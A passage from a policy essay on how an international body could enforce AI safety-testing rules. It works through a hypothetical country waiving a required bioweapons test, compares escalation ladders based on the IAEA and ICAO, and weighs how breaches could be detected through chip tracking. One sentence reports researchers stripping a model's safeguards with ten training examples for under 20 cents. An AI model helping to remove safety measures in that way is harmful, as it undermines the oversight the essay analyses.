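Suppose countries have agreed that developers must test every large model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it. The regulator in Norland, an imaginary country, lets a developer skip the test so that the developer can beat a foreign competitor to release.

The first table follows Gomes's steps. The Board's voting rule comes from the IAEA, the veto comes from the Security Council, and the deadlines are invented. Day 0 is the day the body's staff notice the problem.

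| Rung | Evidence | Who decides | Deadline | Consequence | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Chip records show a large training run but no test | Head of staff, no vote | Day 30 for a reply | Closer scrutiny | Norland claims that a different test was just as good |
| Finding of non-compliance | Norland's reply and the regulator's waiver | Board, simple majority | Day 90, the next Board meeting | Norland must have the model tested within 90 days | Norland's allies ask for more time to talk |
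| Suspension | Still no test | Board, simple majority | Day 180 | Norland loses access to shared infrastructure | Members that use Norland's data centres object |
| Referral | No test after another 90 days | Board, simple majority | Day 270 | The case goes to the enforcement body | The Board postpones its report, as it did with Iran |
| Enforcement | The Board's file and Norland's defence | Enforcement body, majority with no veto | None | Export controls | One permanent member vetoes them |

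The second table combines Trager and colleagues' certificate with ICAO's timetable for safety concerns. It adds an assumed rule, similar to the snapback in the Iran deal, that the certificate lapses unless members vote to keep it.

| Rung | Evidence | Who decides | Deadline | Consequence | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | An auditor finds the waiver in the regulator's files | Audit team, no vote | Day 0 | The team tells Norland immediately | The regulator hides the waiver |
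| First notice | The waiver and the model's release date | Staff committee, majority | Day 15 | Norland has 15 days to reply | The committee accepts the waiver as a lawful exception |
| Finding of non-compliance | Norland's reply | Staff committee, majority | Day 30 | All members can read the finding | Norland promises reform and the committee closes the case too early |
| Loss of certificate | Still no test, and the waiver stands | Nobody, unless two thirds of members vote to save the certificate | Day 120 | The certificate lapses | Norland finds enough allies |
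| Trade restrictions | The lapsed certificate | Each member, under its own law | From day 120 | Bans on Norland's AI products and on chip sales to Norland | Governments do not apply their own laws |

The referral design needs four votes against Norland before export controls begin. If each vote has an independent 80 percent chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. The certification design needs two votes, so the chance is 64 percent if nobody intervenes to preserve the certificate and members apply the bans. Real votes aren't independent, but each additional vote gives Norland another chance to avoid sanctions. The chance that sanctions take effect is q in the deterrence inequality, and both figures are below the 83 percent needed in the earlier example.

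The certification design is faster once a case begins, but the breach may take much longer to discover. At ICAO's recent pace, auditors might not visit Norland for years, whereas chip records could reveal the breach within days. A body could therefore use Gomes's chip records to detect breaches and ICAO's timetable to handle the cases that follow.

The trade restrictions would also harm every company in Norland that exports AI products or buys foreign chips, including those that had followed the rules, so other governments might hesitate to impose them over one missed test. An extra enforcement step that banned only the untested model would be easier to use.

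### Objections about detection

The IAEA can measure uranium in kilograms, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers word a question can significantly change the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a model as safe.

Researchers also disagree about which models to regulate. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations. By the formula used earlier for the EU's threshold, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 calculations. The strictest proposal would cover that model, but one with a threshold of 10^23 would not.

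One reply is to check whether developers follow an agreed procedure. Nobody has to measure the model's safety to find out whether Norland's developer ran the test before release. But a developer could run the test badly and still comply. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, would instead make developers provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Uncertainty would then count against the developer, but somebody would still have to judge the evidence, and the rule could block many harmless models.

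Software is also much harder to track than nuclear material. A thief can copy a model without removing the original, and anyone can share a published one. Gomes therefore treats the IAEA as a guide to what an AI body might do, not as a close match. He compares downloadable models to encryption software, which export controls failed to contain in the 1990s.

Gomes and Belfield both argue that inspectors should track chips. Belfield notes that training a frontier model requires huge data centres, and that many of the steps in making the chips can each be done by only one to three companies worldwide. Nuclear goods under export control have from six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if developers learned to train powerful models with far less computing power or across scattered sites.

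Chip records would still be incomplete. Older chips do not keep them, and Gomes cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. People can also change a model cheaply after its official tests. In one experiment he describes, researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. So the body could probably detect a large undeclared training run, but not every dangerous version of a model made after testing.

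An inspector who learns enough to judge a frontier model may also learn how to build one, and Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets. They propose that each country's regulator examine its companies, while the IAIO examines the regulator. This protects company secrets, but it works badly in the Norland case, where the regulator is at fault and also controls the evidence.

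Gomes hopes cryptography could let a developer prove it had followed a rule without revealing the model, but he says doing this for the total computing power used in training is still a research problem. Until that is solved, whistleblowers would be important. Other governments could also make their own assessments, as the American FAA does in aviation, although companies would have good reason to fear espionage.

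### Objections about escalation

Models change faster than international bodies work. This affects detection, because an audit may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. It affects escalation even more. In the hypothetical referral, the case takes nine months to reach the enforcement body even without delays, and by then the developer could be selling a newer model. If the developer had published the original model, nobody could recall all the copies.

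Trager and colleagues argue that national regulators can respond quickly, and that an international body can certify those regulators without keeping up with every model. This approach works well if the regulator wants to enforce the rules, but it doesn't help when the regulator itself has granted the waiver. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty's power to pause development would fit that case better, if the institutes could use it without waiting for Norland's consent.

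The hardest objection to these proposals is that the United States and China host most of the leading developers. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 percent. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states' interests differ more over AI than they did over nuclear power or aviation.

If Norland were one of these two countries, it could veto enforcement by the Security Council. Even without the veto, a smaller country that banned American AI products might harm its own companies more than American ones, and it could hardly threaten to cut off chips that American companies design. China is more vulnerable to a chip ban, but the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so a ban imposed after a finding would do less additional harm. ICAO's finding against Russia had the same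 weakness.

Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries and reserving board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's Board does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats might persuade the two leading countries to join, but would also give them more influence over cases against themselves. If both joined, each would have a strong reason to investigate the other, but also a reason to exaggerate its findings. Without them, the body could probably pressure medium-sized countries that need foreign chips and customers, but it would not reach most of the leading developers.

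### Where governments stand

Governments have so far agreed mostly on forums for discussing AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy. Governments use the Dialogue to compare experiences, and its co-chairs write a summary. The resolution that created them gives neither body a procedure for dealing with non-compliance, and both deal only with civilian AI.

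Governments could propose an enforcement procedure at the General Assembly's meeting on 15 December 2026 or at the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. But they would first have to agree on a standard specific enough to determine whether a country has broken it.

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 has no inspectors, but it can ask other organisations to assess countries. In 2009 its leaders called on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to publish a list of high-risk jurisdictions by February 2010. Britain could propose that the G20 make a similar request for AI, but the United States and China would both have to agree, and no organisation yet has as much experience grading governments on AI as FATF has on financial crime.

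The United States and China have also agreed to talk directly. In September 2026 the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help each country learn about accidents in the other if both report honestly. But it sets no shared standard, so neither country could use it to find the other non-compliant.
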